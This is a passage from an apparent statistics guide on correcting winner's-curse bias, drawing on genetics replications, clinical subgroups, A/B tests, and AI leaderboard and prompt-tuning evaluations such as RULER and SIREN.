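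A correction predicts what would happen if someone repeated the same measurement under the same conditions. It can't account for effects that depend on those conditions, such as a program that works in San Jose because of connections with local employers, or a model weakness that depends on one benchmark's style of question.

*Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to every position in a ranking, so an evaluator can also correct the estimates for slices where the model looked unusually good.

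### How the corrections compare on genetic data

Forde and colleagues compared the main families of corrections, first on simulated studies with a million genetic variants each. At the standard genetic cutoff, conditional likelihood often made the estimates less accurate, particularly in the larger studies, because it overcorrected results close to the cutoff. The bootstrap reduced the typical error (the root mean squared error) by 15% on average.

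They then used real data on body mass index (BMI), type 2 diabetes and height from UK Biobank, a large British health database. For each trait they divided about 333,000 people at random into two halves, corrected the significant results from one half, and compared them with the uncorrected estimates from the other. Then they swapped the halves and repeated the comparison. The table gives the mean squared error in units of 0.00001, and lower is better. A figure can be negative because the calculation subtracts the estimated noise in the comparison half.

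| Correction | BMI 1 | BMI 2 | Diabetes 1 | Diabetes 2 | Height 1 | Height 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 148 | 641 | 358 | 142 | 206 |
| Conditional likelihood (peak) | 167 | 162 | 811 | 217 | 457 | 408 |
| Empirical Bayes (original version) | 36 | 58 | 2,354 | 371 | 109 | 146 |
| Bootstrap | 33 | 57 | 1,964 | −40 | 111 | 148 |
| FDR transformation | 39 | 56 | 2,390 | −130 | 115 | 149 |

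Conditional likelihood doubled or tripled the error for height. Its other two variants did better than the estimate at the likelihood's peak on most of the six datasets, but on four they were still worse than no correction. Forde and colleagues found no clear winner among the remaining families of methods, which performed about equally well on BMI and height. For those two traits, the bootstrap cut the error by 40% on average.

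In the first diabetes column, only 31 variants passed the cutoff, and they amounted to only one or two independent findings because neighboring variants tend to be inherited together. Those findings happened to be larger in the other half of the data, so shrinking them increased the error, and the bootstrap tripled it. Based on a brief further investigation, the researchers suggest having at least 30 independent significant findings before relying on empirical Bayes, the bootstrap or the FDR transformation.

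Few evaluations will have 30 significant slices that don't overlap. The figure of 30 comes from genetics and may not apply exactly to AI evaluation, but it is a good reason to distrust a precise-looking correction of a single bad slice. The case against conditional likelihood is weaker for AI evaluation than the table suggests. In the simulations, the method reduced bias in smaller studies of traits influenced by many variants. Those studies had low power, as small benchmark slices do. The method is still noisy, and Huang, Ritchie and colleagues (2018), in *Power, false discovery rate and Winner's Curse in eQTL studies*, note that likelihood corrections of this kind overcorrect more when samples are small.

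### Adding a replication sample

An evaluator who does have some replication data can correct the discovery estimate and combine it with the replication estimate. This is how the Bowden and Dudbridge estimator gets its extra precision.

The calculation is fairly simple when the evaluator picked the slice only because it ranked first. Suppose that the discovery and replication splits are the same size, each giving a standard error of 9.2 points for the slice. Let Y be the average of the two estimates and c the discovery error rate of the runner-up. The unbiased estimate is

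Y − 6.5 × φ(w) / Φ(w), where w = (Y − c) / 6.5.

In the earlier example, the unluckiest slice had 47% errors in discovery and 30% in replication, so Y was 38.5%. If the runner-up had 43% errors in discovery, the correction is a little over 8 points and the estimate is about 30%. If the runner-up had only 35%, luck contributed less to the slice ranking first, and the estimate is about 35%.

Zhong and Prentice (2008) use conditional likelihood to correct the combined estimate for having passed a cutoff. Forde and colleagues report that the best of these conditional-likelihood estimators was almost unbiased except at very low power, but that all of them tended to vary more than the uncorrected estimate when power was low or moderate.

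Estimates for the candidates that aren't picked need correcting too. *Estimation in multi‐arm two‐stage trials with treatment selection and time‐to‐event endpoint* shows that when medical trials drop treatments partway through, the dropped treatments look worse than they are. The effect is small when there are many candidates. With 20 equal slices, for example, each unpicked slice looks only about 0.6 points too easy on average.

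### What the analyst has to know

None of these methods can work from the reported result alone. Conditional likelihood and the bootstrap also require the selection rule, though empirical Bayes can do without it. For conditional likelihood, the rule is the cutoff, and switching between a one-sided and a two-sided test changed the corrected estimate of the 15-point gap from 8 points to 5. For the bootstrap, the rule is the whole search, because the simulation has to repeat it. If the evaluator tried four definitions of "long question" and kept the one with the most striking result, the simulation has to try all four as well.

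A shrinkage correction needs the full set of candidates, including the unremarkable ones. If an evaluator keeps only the slices with high error rates, those rates will look typical, and the correction will shrink them too little. The hybrid and projection intervals also need to cover every candidate that could have won.

The third requirement is knowing the dependence between results, which caused the problem with the diabetes data. Slices such as "long questions" and "legal questions" may contain many of the same items, so the same bad luck might produce two alarming results. Items can also be clustered inside a slice. If this clustering doubles the standard error from 6.5 to 13 points, the empirical Bayes estimate for the 12-point excess falls from 3.3 points to 1.

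### Better estimates and better choices

Correcting the winner's score often doesn't change which candidate wins. Suppose prompt A has a true accuracy of 72% and prompt B has 70%, but A scores 73% on the benchmark and B scores 75%, so the evaluator picks B. A perfect correction would reduce B's score to 70%, but the evaluator would still have picked the less accurate prompt.

Berman and colleagues separate three quantities in a case like this. The selective winner's curse is the gap between the winner's score and its own true value, here 75 − 70 = 5 points. The global winner's curse is the gap between the winner's score and the true value of the best option, here 75 − 72 = 3 points. Regret is what the evaluator loses by not choosing the best option, here 72 − 70 = 2 points. The three always satisfy

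selective winner's curse − global winner's curse = regret.

Subtracting a correction from the winning score after the choice reduces the first two by the same amount and leaves regret unchanged. Regret depends only on which option the evaluator picks, so the way to reduce it is to use as much data as possible for picking. For two options whose true values differ by Δ, the expected regret is

Δ × Φ( −Δ / s ),

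where s is the standard error of the difference between their scores. If each prompt has its own 500 items, s is about 2.9 points and the evaluator picks the worse prompt 24% of the time. If half of the items are set aside for replication, that rises to 31%. The loss can be larger with more options. In simulations based on JOBSTART, Andrews and colleagues found that choosing a site with half of the data reduced the average true effect of the chosen site by over 25%.

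Berman and colleagues also compared the methods in simulations based on data from Optimizely, a platform where companies test versions of a web page. They set 82% of the versions to have no effect and varied the number of versions from two to ten. With few versions, cross-fitting had the least bias and empirical Bayes had the smallest mean squared error, but the bootstrap improved relative to the other methods as the number of versions grew. The hybrid intervals and a new method from the paper had close to their nominal 95% coverage throughout. No method had lower regret than picking the version with the highest uncorrected score.

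Empirical Bayes can change the ranking when some candidates have much less data than others. Suppose one slice has 50% errors on 20 items and another has 40% errors on 200 items, where the average error rate is 30% and τ = 4 points as before. The first slice's excess shrinks from 20 points to under 3, and the second's from 10 points to 6. An evaluator deciding which weakness to fix first should probably start with the second, even though the first slice's measured excess is twice as large. When all the slices are the same size, the formula shrinks every gap by the same proportion, so the ranking doesn't change.

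Corrections also help in deciding whether to act at all. If a new prompt appears to beat the current one by 3 points and switching is worthwhile only for a gain of at least 2, a corrected gain of 1 point is a reason to keep the current prompt. But removing bias usually adds variance. As Berman and colleagues point out, the corrected estimate can become so noisy that a decision-maker can't tell whether the winner is better than the existing option, and might turn down a real improvement.

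## What happened when other sciences used these methods?

Genetics offers the best record, because genome-wide association studies often retest their strongest variants in a second group of people. Hundreds of published studies therefore include two estimates of the same variant's effect, one from the data used to select the variant and one from new data. Anyone can apply a winner's-curse correction to the first estimate and check whether it predicts the second.

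Palmer and Pe'er did this for quantitative traits, which are measurements such as height rather than diagnoses. They found 332 papers with attempted replications, but only 100 included enough information to use. In those 100 papers, researchers had tested 2,691 variants again in a second group. To avoid counting neighboring variants as separate findings, Palmer and Pe'er kept one at random from each stretch of the genome, which left 1,652 independent locations, or loci.

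For each locus they calculated the power of the replication, first from the published effect and then from an effect corrected with Zhong and Prentice's conditional likelihood. The sum of the powers is the number of loci expected to replicate. For example, three loci with power of 90%, 50% and 20% should produce 1.6 replications on average.

If the published effects had been accurate, about 1,498 of the 1,652 loci should have reached p < 0.05 in the second group, but only 793 did. The corrected effects predicted 888 replications, which removes most of the gap. Many of the effects were probably real but smaller than published, and the second groups were too small to detect them reliably.

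| Papers | Pass rule | Loci | Predicted without correction | Predicted with correction | Replicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | p < 0.05 | 1,652 | 1,498 | 888 | 793 |
| All 100 | Bonferroni within each paper | 1,652 | 1,235 | 610 | 519 |
| 39 with similar ancestry and accurate sample sizes | p < 0.05 | 707 | not reported | 458 | 457 |
| The same 39 | Bonferroni within each paper | 707 | not reported | 316 | 304 |

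### Why the correction missed in the other 61 papers

The corrected prediction for all 100 papers was still 95 loci too high, far more than chance would explain. Palmer and Pe'er attribute the excess to two features of the papers.

In 13 papers, researchers searched for variants in people of one continental ancestry and retested them in people of another. The effect was clearest among the tenth of loci with the highest power, where significantly fewer replicated than predicted. The winner's curse can't explain this, since it hardly affects very strong results. A variant that stands out in a study is often just a marker for a nearby variant that affects the trait. If the two usually occur together in Europeans but not in East Asians, the marker stops working in East Asians. This lowers the expected number of replications most among strong findings, which were otherwise almost certain to replicate,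 while weak ones were fairly likely to fail anyway. A benchmark weakness could disappear in a similar way if the replication items came from a different source.

The other problem was that 48 of the 87 papers that kept to one ancestry gave a single sample size for all variants. Replication samples often combine several groups of people, and some groups have no data on some variants. Suppose a paper reports 10,000 people, which would give 80% power for a particular variant, but only 5,000 of them had data on it. The real power is about 51%, so a prediction based on the reported sample size will be too high even if the correction got the effect exactly right.

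That leaves the 39 papers in the table, where the prediction was off by a single locus. Such a close match is somewhat suspect because the 39 are a subset of a larger collection that didn't fit. Palmer and Pe'er checked whether the fit improved only because having fewer loci made a mismatch harder to detect. When they simulated random subsets of similar power, an improvement this large occurred less than once in a thousand simulations. They also reran the analysis of the 39 papers with each study's maximum sample size in place of the accurate ones, and the predictions no longer matched. This is stronger evidence, since the papers were the same and only the sample sizes changed. Palmer and Pe'er concede that careful reporting may go along with other good habits that made these findings replicate as expected. They also could not properly separate the two problems, because only four papers had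 both mixed ancestry and accurate sample sizes.

Conditional likelihood did well here but badly in Forde and colleagues' comparison because that comparison penalized the error on each variant, while errors in opposite directions cancel out in a count over 707 loci. A correction can therefore be too noisy to trust for one finding and still give a good forecast for a large batch. The correction also helped rank individual loci. Given one locus that replicated and one that didn't, the corrected effects give the first one better odds of replicating about 79% of the time, compared with 58% for the uncorrected effects and 50% for chance.

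### One health database, split 100 times

Jiang, Gill and colleagues (2022) split the same data 100 times in *An empirical investigation into the impact of winner's curse*, whereas other published papers report one split each. They randomly divided 367,644 people from UK Biobank into three equal groups and searched the first group for genetic variants linked to BMI, then repeated both steps with newly drawn groups.

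Variants at 359 loci passed the standard cutoff in at least one of the 100 searches. Only seven loci had a variant that passed every time, and a typical search found 39. Even with more than 120,000 people in each group, the list of discoveries depended heavily on who happened to be in the first group.

To measure the overstatement, the researchers compared a variant's average effect in the searches where it passed with its average over all 100. For variants that only just reached the cutoff in their best search, the published effect would have been 1.5 to 5 times too large. For variants whose best p-value was around 10⁻¹³, the inflation was between 10% and 25%, and for the nine strongest variants it was close to zero. A fixed cutoff should produce this pattern, because a variant passes only if its estimated effect is at least about 5.45 standard errors from zero. A variant whose true effect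 is 3 standard errors will therefore be overstated by at least 80% whenever it passes, while one whose true effect is 10 standard errors passes nearly every time, so there is almost no selection.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether this inflation affects the conclusions people draw from such variants. They used Mendelian randomization, which treats inherited variants as a natural experiment. If the variants that raise BMI also raise the risk of heart disease in proportion, a higher BMI probably causes heart disease. The estimate is roughly the variants' effect on heart disease divided by their effect on BMI, so it is too large if the effect on heart disease is inflated and too small if the effect on BMI is inflated.

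With separate groups for the search and for each of the two effects, one extra unit of BMI raised the odds of heart disease by an estimated 8.6%. The estimate fell to 7.5% when the search group also supplied the BMI effects, and rose to 10.0% when it supplied the heart disease effects instead. These biases are much smaller than a factor of five, partly because the calculation gives the most weight to the strongest variants. In every split, the main analysis found that higher BMI increases the risk.

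The corrections did little here. The FDR transformation moved the 7.5% to 7.6% and the 10.0% to 9.8%, about an eighth of the way to the result from separate groups. A second method, designed for weak and selected variants, moved the 10.0% the wrong way, to 10.4%. Using a stricter cutoff from the start reduced the bias much more, but it leaves fewer variants. Jiang and colleagues suggest that corrections may be more useful for choosing robust variants than for adjusting the estimates of variants already chosen.

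### Ten psoriasis variants

The psoriasis example from Zhou and Wright is much smaller, but it tests several corrections against a real replication. The original study compared 1,350 patients with 1,400 healthy people on 480,000 variants, and the replication had 5,000 of each group. All ten variants had weaker effects in the replication, which would happen about once in a thousand tries if each estimate were equally likely to go up or down. Four lost more than half of their apparent effect, including one near *SMARCA4*, whose estimated increase in the odds of psoriasis fell from 37% to 9%.

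Zhou and Wright's own method came closer to the replication results than an existing bootstrap did, though both shrank the medium-sized effects somewhat too much. Conditional likelihood did fairly well with a cutoff of p < 0.0005. With the standard genome-wide cutoff, it did worse than no correction, because the version they used sets the estimated effect to zero for every variant that misses the cutoff, and most of the ten variants missed it. An analyst without the replication data could not have known that 0.0005 was the better choice.

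### Split samples in economics and political science

Social scientists often guard against selective reporting by registering a pre-analysis plan, but they can only register effects they have already thought of. *Using Split Samples to Improve Inference on Causal Effects* (Fafchamps and Labonne, 2017) compares such plans with data splitting. The comparison uses simulations, so it shows how well splitting should work, not how published findings have fared.

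The main simulation again has 100 hypotheses and one real effect, here of 0.2 standard deviations. A researcher with a plan tests ten outcomes on the full sample, while a researcher with a split can search all 100. Both use a Bonferroni correction. The plan has more power if it is certain to include the right outcome. If there is a 75% chance that it does, the split has more power once the sample exceeds 2,300 people. That threshold falls to 1,500 people at 50% and 700 at 25%. The split does better in large samples because a plan with a 25% chance of leaving out the real effect can't have more than 75% power, however many people take part.

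The split still needs a lot of data. It takes about 3,000 people to exceed 80% power for an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and 10,000 or more for an effect of 0.1. If people come in clusters of 20, such as villages, and are mildly similar within each cluster, the sample needed for the larger effect rises to 5,000. If they are somewhat more similar, it rises to 8,000. Fafchamps and Labonne advise against the method when each participant is expensive to treat and the sample has to be small.

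For a model with a 30% error rate, 0.2 standard deviations is about 9 points, so the effect is comparable to the weaknesses in the earlier examples. The sample sizes differ, though. All 3,000 people in the simulation provide data on all 100 outcomes, whereas a benchmark item only provides data on the slices it belongs to. A benchmark with 3,000 items and 20 separate slices has 150 items per slice, and splitting the benchmark in half leaves 75 per slice in each half.

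### Subgroup claims in clinical trials

Medical researchers have the same problem with slices when they report that a drug works better in a subgroup, such as women or older patients. Most trials are too small to detect such differences reliably. Suppose a trial has 80% power to detect the drug's overall effect, and half of the patients are women. The difference between the effect in women and the effect in men has twice the standard error of the overall effect. Even if that difference is as large as the overall effect, which would be a dramatic finding, the trial has only about 29% power to detect it. When the estimated difference is statistically significant, it will overstate the true difference by about 85% on average.

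Wallach, Sullivan and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Evidence of Statistical Support and Corroboration of Subgroup Claims in Randomized Clinical Trials*, examined 117 subgroup claims from the abstracts of 64 trials. Only 46 had a significant test for a difference between the subgroups. The trial teams had planned 13 of those 46 analyses in advance and adjusted one for multiple testing. Later researchers had tried to corroborate just five of the 46, and none of the attempts found a significant difference.

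Five is a small number, and later studies can lack power too, so this doesn't prove the original claims were false. It is at least as worrying that nobody had tried to confirm the other 41 claims. Genetics journals came to expect a second sample in the discovery paper, whereas a subgroup finding from a clinical trial could reach the abstract without one.

### Winning features in A/B tests

In an A/B test, a company shows a new version of a product to randomly chosen users and compares them with users who see the old one. It usually launches the versions that do significantly better, then adds up their measured gains to report what the team achieved. Suppose a company tests 100 changes that do nothing and launches those that pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. About five will pass, with an average apparent gain of about 2.1 standard errors. The company will then report a total gain of about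 10 standard errors from changes that had no effect.

Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, estimate the bias in this total, the combined effect of the launched features. This is easier than estimating the bias in each feature's effect, for the same reason that Palmer and Pe'er could forecast a count better than a single locus. The estimate may be enough for a company that wants to know whether its whole testing program is worthwhile, but it doesn't help much with deciding whether one particular feature was worth keeping.

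In *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2021) studied single features by taking 1,026 experiments that measured user engagement and randomly splitting each experiment's users into two halves. In the first half, 168 experiments had p < 0.1. About 103 would have passed even if none of the changes had any effect, so chance could account for a large share of the 168. Comparing the two halves across the selected experiments indicates how much to shrink a typical winner's estimated effect. They report that their corrections reduced bias and improved the coverage of the intervals compared with existing methods, in both simulated and real examples.

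The bias can also affect budgets. *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), a paper from Amazon, points out that companies use these totals to divide resources between product groups, and that the standard estimates can significantly overstate a group's impact. A group that runs many noisy tests will tend to gain at the expense of one that runs a few precise ones. The paper recommends a Bayesian estimate, which removes the bias if the company's assumptions about the spread of true effects are right. The blog post *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the "winner's curse"* gives similar advice in response to a correction from Airbnb. A multilevel model, another form of shrinkage, estimates all the experiments together.

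### The conditions behind the successes

The corrections worked best where the analyst knew the full list of candidates. In genetics, that list is the set of variants the study measured, and an A/B testing platform can get it from its log of experiments. Even geneticists often report too little about how they used the list. At least 58% of the papers that Palmer and Pe'er collected lacked the minimum information needed to support their replication claims, and only 39 of the 332 met every condition for an accurate prediction.

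The analyst also has to count the candidates in the right units. In simulations of gene activity, Huang and colleagues applied a standard procedure for controlling the false discovery rate to every pair of genetic variant and gene. The target was 5% false discoveries, but in some of the largest simulated studies more than 60% of the genes they flagged were false. A single real effect could make hundreds of neighboring variants significant, and the procedure counted each as a separate discovery. This inflated the total so much that many false genes could be flagged without exceeding the 5% limit. Adjusting within each gene first, and then across genes, mostly solved the problem. Overlapping benchmark slices could cause the same problem in AI evaluation.

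The genetic predictions also relied on a stated cutoff, and Palmer and Pe'er excluded papers that didn't select variants by a strict one. They still found signs of a second, unstated selection. Papers in the more prestigious journals, most notably *Nature Genetics*, had more successful replications than expected from their statistical power, and papers elsewhere had fewer. Journals probably preferred papers whose replications had gone well. If so, the replication estimates are also subject to the winner's curse, because journals selected on them.

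Much of the improvement that people might credit to the corrections came from large samples. In the gene activity simulations, the overstatement grew as power fell. When power was high, it was no longer apparent, and corrected and uncorrected estimates were nearly the same. A bootstrap made the estimates more accurate when power was low or moderate, but it could not correct findings that were false to begin with. When a study had only 100 people, findings about uncommon variants were very likely to be false whichever multiple-testing method Huang and colleagues used.

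Finally, the second sample has to resemble the first. In genetics, the predictions failed when ancestry was mixed. The San Jose job-training program failed at its new sites, even though a correction for selection had barely changed its estimate. Palmer and Pe'er looked only at replications reported in the same paper as the discovery, done by the same team and often with the same methods. They warn that independent teams may succeed much less often.

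## Do corrections work on leaderboard scores and tuned prompts?

A public leaderboard is a good place to try a winner's-curse correction if it publishes results for every task, because the analyst can see how every listed candidate did on each item. Tuned prompts are harder to correct because tuning software writes new prompts in response to earlier scores, and many of the prompts are near-copies of each other. In the tests so far, corrections have removed most of the average overstatement from leading scores. Whether they work for tuned prompts depends on which prompt the corrected score is for.

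### Resampling a leaderboard

Xu and colleagues call their correction RULER, short for Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report. It is a version of the bootstrap, and it starts from a table with one row per task and one column per model:

1. Draw tasks at random from the table, allowing repeats, but draw fewer than the benchmark has. For a benchmark of 500 tasks, the default is 268, which is 500 to the power 0.9.
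2. Score every model on the drawn tasks and rank the models again.
3. Take the model that now comes first, and record how far its new score exceeds its score on the full benchmark.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the excess.
5. Multiply the average by √(268/500) ≈ 0.73, because scores on 268 tasks contain more luck than scores on 500.

The same steps give an adjustment for second place, third place and so on. On the February 2026 SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, the adjustment was 1.1 points for first place and about 0.7 for second. Two systems were tied for first at 79.2%, so subtracting the average of the two adjustments, 0.9 points, gives each a corrected score of 78.3%.

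Drawing fewer tasks addresses the ordinary bootstrap's main weakness, which is making closely matched models look further apart than they are. With 268 tasks, the noise is about 1.4 times larger but the observed gaps stay the same, so near-tied models swap places more often, as equal models would. Each draw also takes a task's whole row of results, which preserves any tendency of the models to fail the same tasks. Xu and colleagues prove that the correction removes the main part of the bias as the benchmark grows, if the models fall into groups of exactly equal ability with clear gaps between them. Real models don't fall into such groups, so the practical tests matter more than the proof.

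The adjustment depends on rank, so whichever system is third loses 0.6 points and whichever is fourth loses 0.7. The adjusted 78.3% is therefore an estimate of how good the leaders of a board like this one really are on average. It is not evidence that these two systems in particular were lucky.

Xu and colleagues advise developers to claim a new record only if their lead exceeds the estimated inflation. This rule of thumb is cautious, but it doesn't test the lead itself, because the scores just below the top are inflated too. The leaders were 0.4 points ahead of third place before the adjustment and 0.1 after it, so selection had inflated the lead by only about 0.3 points.

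### Half-splits and simulated leaderboards

To test RULER, the researchers randomly split the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks into two halves. They ranked the models on one half, computed the adjustments from that half alone, and scored the same models on the other half. They repeated this 200 times per benchmark. Averaged over the benchmarks, the size of the mean error in the first-place score fell from 2.38 points to 0.73. The table shows seven of the 14 benchmarks. Its last two columns give the first-place score minus the same model's score on the other half, so a negative figure means the correction went too far.

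| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score (%) | Adjusted top score (%) | Half-split error before | Half-split error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 1.96 | 0.18 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8 | 77.3 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 7.83 | 3.22 |
| LiveBench, pooled | 318 | 81 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 0.24 | −0.61 |
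| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 4.35 | −1.59 |
| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2 | 82.0 | 4.58 | 1.53 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 0.22 | −0.41 |

RULER overcorrected the first-place score on five of the 14 benchmarks. On two of them, pooled LiveBench and Tau2 Telecom, it increased the error. Both had a clear leader, so there was very little inflation to remove. The largest remaining error was on LiveBench instruction following, where each half had only 25 tasks for ranking 81 models.

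The half-split figures are averages over 200 splits, so they don't show how far off a single corrected score is likely to be. To estimate that error, Xu and colleagues simulated 100 leaderboards resembling SWE-bench Verified, with 173 models whose true scores they knew. They compared RULER with the ordinary bootstrap, empirical Bayes, and a half-split correction, which measures the average drop in score from one half to the other and scales it down for the full benchmark.

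| Correction | Remaining overstatement of the winner (points) | Typical error of the winner's score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| RULER | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Empirical Bayes | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Repeated half-splits | 0.06 | 1.64 |

RULER removed 85% of the bias but only about a fifth of the typical error. The rest of the error is sampling noise, which a correction can't remove. Half-splitting left almost no bias, but its adjustment was noisier.

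Empirical Bayes probably did poorly because it shrank scores toward the average of all 173 models. Those models differ so much in ability that the method treats nearly all of the spread in scores as real and barely shrinks any of them. But the spread across the whole leaderboard is a poor measure of the differences among the few closely matched models at the top.

In a simulation of two models on a 500-task benchmark, RULER helped when their true scores were close but overcorrected when they were far apart. With true scores of 50% and 50.5%, the winning score was 1.23 points too high on average, and RULER reduced that error to 0.22. With true scores of 50% and 60%, the winning score was less than 0.01 points too high on average, but RULER still subtracted about 0.18. Berman and colleagues likewise found that when one option is clearly best, leaving its score uncorrected often gives the smallest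 error.

The size of the adjustment also depends on how many tasks are drawn. Xu and colleagues fixed their default before looking at the results, and on every benchmark it gave the smallest adjustment of the six settings they tried. Across those settings, the first-place adjustment ranged from 1.1 to 1.9 points on SWE-bench Verified and from 0.1 to 2.6 points on pooled LiveBench. The low figure is more believable for LiveBench, because small draws are known to overcorrect when there is a clear leader.

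A benchmark designer can use the same numbers to decide how many tasks to include. With the February 2026 field of models, a benchmark would need about 630 tasks to keep the expected inflation of the top score to 1 point, about 2,500 to keep it to half a point, and about 63,000 to keep it to a tenth of a point.

RULER can only use the scores on the leaderboard, so it cannot correct for variants that a developer tested privately or for models that saw the tasks in training. It also treats each model's recorded answers as fixed, so it doesn't account for random variation between runs of the same model.

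### Which model is really best?

Adjusting the scores does not settle which system should rank first. In the resampled versions of SWE-bench Verified, the two tied leaders came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-placed system came first 26.4% of the time. RULER also gives each model an interval of plausible ranks and groups models whose intervals share at least one rank. The leading tier contained 13 of the 173 models with 80% intervals and 29 with 99% intervals. Twelve of the 14 benchmarks had more than one model in the leading tier.

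These tiers describe how the ranking changes under resampling, but they come with no guarantee that the best model is in the top one. A method called multiple comparisons with the best aims for such a guarantee. It works roughly like this:

1. Measure how far each model is behind its best rival on the same questions.
2. Resample the questions many times and record how much those gaps move by chance.
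3. Find a margin large enough to cover the chance movements of all the models at once in 95% of the resamples.
4. Keep every model whose gap is smaller than the margin.

The models that remain form a 95% confidence set for the best model. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies this method to data modeled on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of models with downloadable weights. The reported winner was the best model 0% to 58% of the time. The confidence sets contained the best model at least 95% of the time, but each contained 8 to 35 models.

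A low chance of picking the best model matters little when many models are nearly equal, because the wrong pick is almost as good. In the example with true scores of 50% and 50.5%, the worse model won 43% of the time, but picking the winner lost only about 0.2 points on average. A user facing a set of 20 possible winners could reasonably choose the cheapest one. The uncertainty matters more for a developer who advertises first place, because the data don't support that claim.

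*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) describes the zoom correction, which can shorten the list of possible winners by adjusting less for candidates too far behind to have a realistic chance of being best. In all but one problem, it gave a smaller set of possible winners than a standard adjustment for all candidates. On data from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, it narrowed the set to a single model. People also check leaderboards repeatedly as results come in, but an ordinary 95% set is valid for only one look. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) develops rankings meant to stay valid however often someone checks them, and tests them on results from 395 models on six benchmarks.

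The answer also depends on which tasks "best" refers to. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini found that model rankings on MMLU vary substantially between school subjects, so a model that clearly leads on the benchmark's mix of subjects can still be a poor choice for another mix. SWE-bench Verified's tasks are also grouped, with all 500 coming from only 12 software projects. When Xu and colleagues let all the tasks from a project vary together, the first-place adjustment hardly changed, but the leading tier shrank from 13 models to four. Because there are so few projects, they treat this as a stress test rather than a better estimate.

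### Tuned prompts

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains why researchers can't safely report the winning prompt's score on the items used to choose it. Prompt tuning doesn't train the model, so the model can't memorize the items, but the researcher still picks the prompt that happened to do well on them.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a reporting method called SIREN. It takes over after the tuner has finished:

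1. Freeze the tuner's shortlist of prompts, and set aside a pool of items that the tuner never used.
2. Divide the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. Use the scoring half to give each prompt a weight, with higher weights for better scores.
4. Score the prompts on the held-out half and take the weighted average.
5. Repeat with ten different splits and average the results.

The method also gives confidence intervals that account for how an item can change the weights in some splits and the held-out scores in others.

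The main experiments used the math and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with 11 open-weight models. Two tuners, random search and a program called DSPy, each ran with four limits on the amount of text they could process. This gave 176 combinations of subject, model, tuner and limit. The highest score on the pool, which is the figure usually reported, exceeded the researchers' reference value by 3.06 points for math and 1.90 for law with random search, and by 1.43 for math and 1.01 for law with DSPy. SIREN's average error was at most 0.20 points in all four cases. In 167 of the 176 combinations, SIREN also matched the reference on whether tuning had beaten the default prompt, compared with 109 for the highest score.

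### The best prompt or the average prompt?

These results look decisive, but the reference value describes something that few developers would deploy. SIREN gives a prompt with score s a weight proportional to

exp( s / τ ),

where τ is a setting called the temperature. The experiments used τ = 1, with scores measured from 0 to 1. A prompt that is ten points better then has a score 0.1 higher, and its weight is only e^0.1 ≈ 1.1 times as large.

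Suppose the shortlist has one prompt with 40% accuracy and nine with 30%. SIREN gives the best prompt about 11% of the weight, so its estimate is about 31.1%, close to the plain average of 31.0%. That estimate is correct for someone who picks from the shortlist almost at random, but a developer who deploys the best prompt will get 40%.

The MMLU-Pro results show the same effect. For math with random search and the tightest limit, the highest score was 5.19 points above the reference. Zhang and colleagues also picked the best prompt on the scoring half and reported its score on the held-out half, averaged over ten splits. Selection can't inflate that score, yet it was 4.48 points above the reference. Most of the 5.19 points therefore came from the best prompt being better than the typical one, not from luck.

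This can reverse a practical decision. In that same setting, GLM-4 scored 23.2% with its default prompt and 23.3% with the best tuned prompt, while the SIREN estimate was 18.7%. Tuning probably made little difference, because a developer could deploy the best tuned prompt and get roughly the default score. But a developer who relied on the SIREN estimate might conclude that tuning did serious harm.

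Zhang and colleagues examine the problem in an appendix by comparing each method with a target that matches its selection procedure. The highest score was then off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN by 0.24, and both led to the correct conclusion about tuning in 165 of the 176 combinations. Most of SIREN's apparent advantage therefore came from the choice of target.

That doesn't show that the highest score is safe to report. The "fresh" data in this comparison were redraws of the same table of results, and a prompt's score in that table counted as its true accuracy, including any luck it had on the whole pool. SIREN's closeness to the original reference is also weak evidence, because both were averages over splits of the same table, 100,000 for the reference and ten for SIREN.

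A simulation is more informative because the true scores are known. With 50 equally good prompts and a pool of 500 items, the highest score was 4.29 points too high, and its 95% interval contained the true value 49% of the time. SIREN's intervals contained it 94% of the time. It made no difference whether the target was the best prompt's accuracy or the average prompt's, because all the prompts were equally accurate.

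Zhang and colleagues also ran one test on questions that played no part in tuning or reporting. They repeated the whole tuning process 20 times for Qwen3-8B on the law questions. The prompts returned by the tuner scored 32.4% on the unseen questions, and SIREN's reported score was 32.7%. The two figures were close here, but they may not be when the shortlisted prompts differ greatly in quality.

A lower temperature would bring SIREN closer to what developers do. In the example with ten prompts, lowering τ to 0.02 raises the reported figure from 31.1% to 39.4%. But the theory behind the intervals requires weights that change smoothly with the scores, and at a very low temperature the weights jump when two prompts are nearly tied. In one of the paper's simulations, always picking the top prompt reduced the intervals' coverage to 89.8% near a tie, while the smooth weights kept it between 93.7%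 and 96.0%.

A developer who plans to deploy one prompt would do better to choose it first and then score it once on held-out items. SIREN makes more sense for judging the shortlist as a whole. Reports of a SIREN result should include the temperature and preferably the shortlist's plain average.

### Counting near-copies

Some corrections use the number of prompts tried, N. A common formula subtracts √(2 ln N) standard errors from the best score. For 105 prompts, that is about three standard errors. With 100 test items and accuracy of about 50%, the standard error is 5 points, so the correction is about 15 points.

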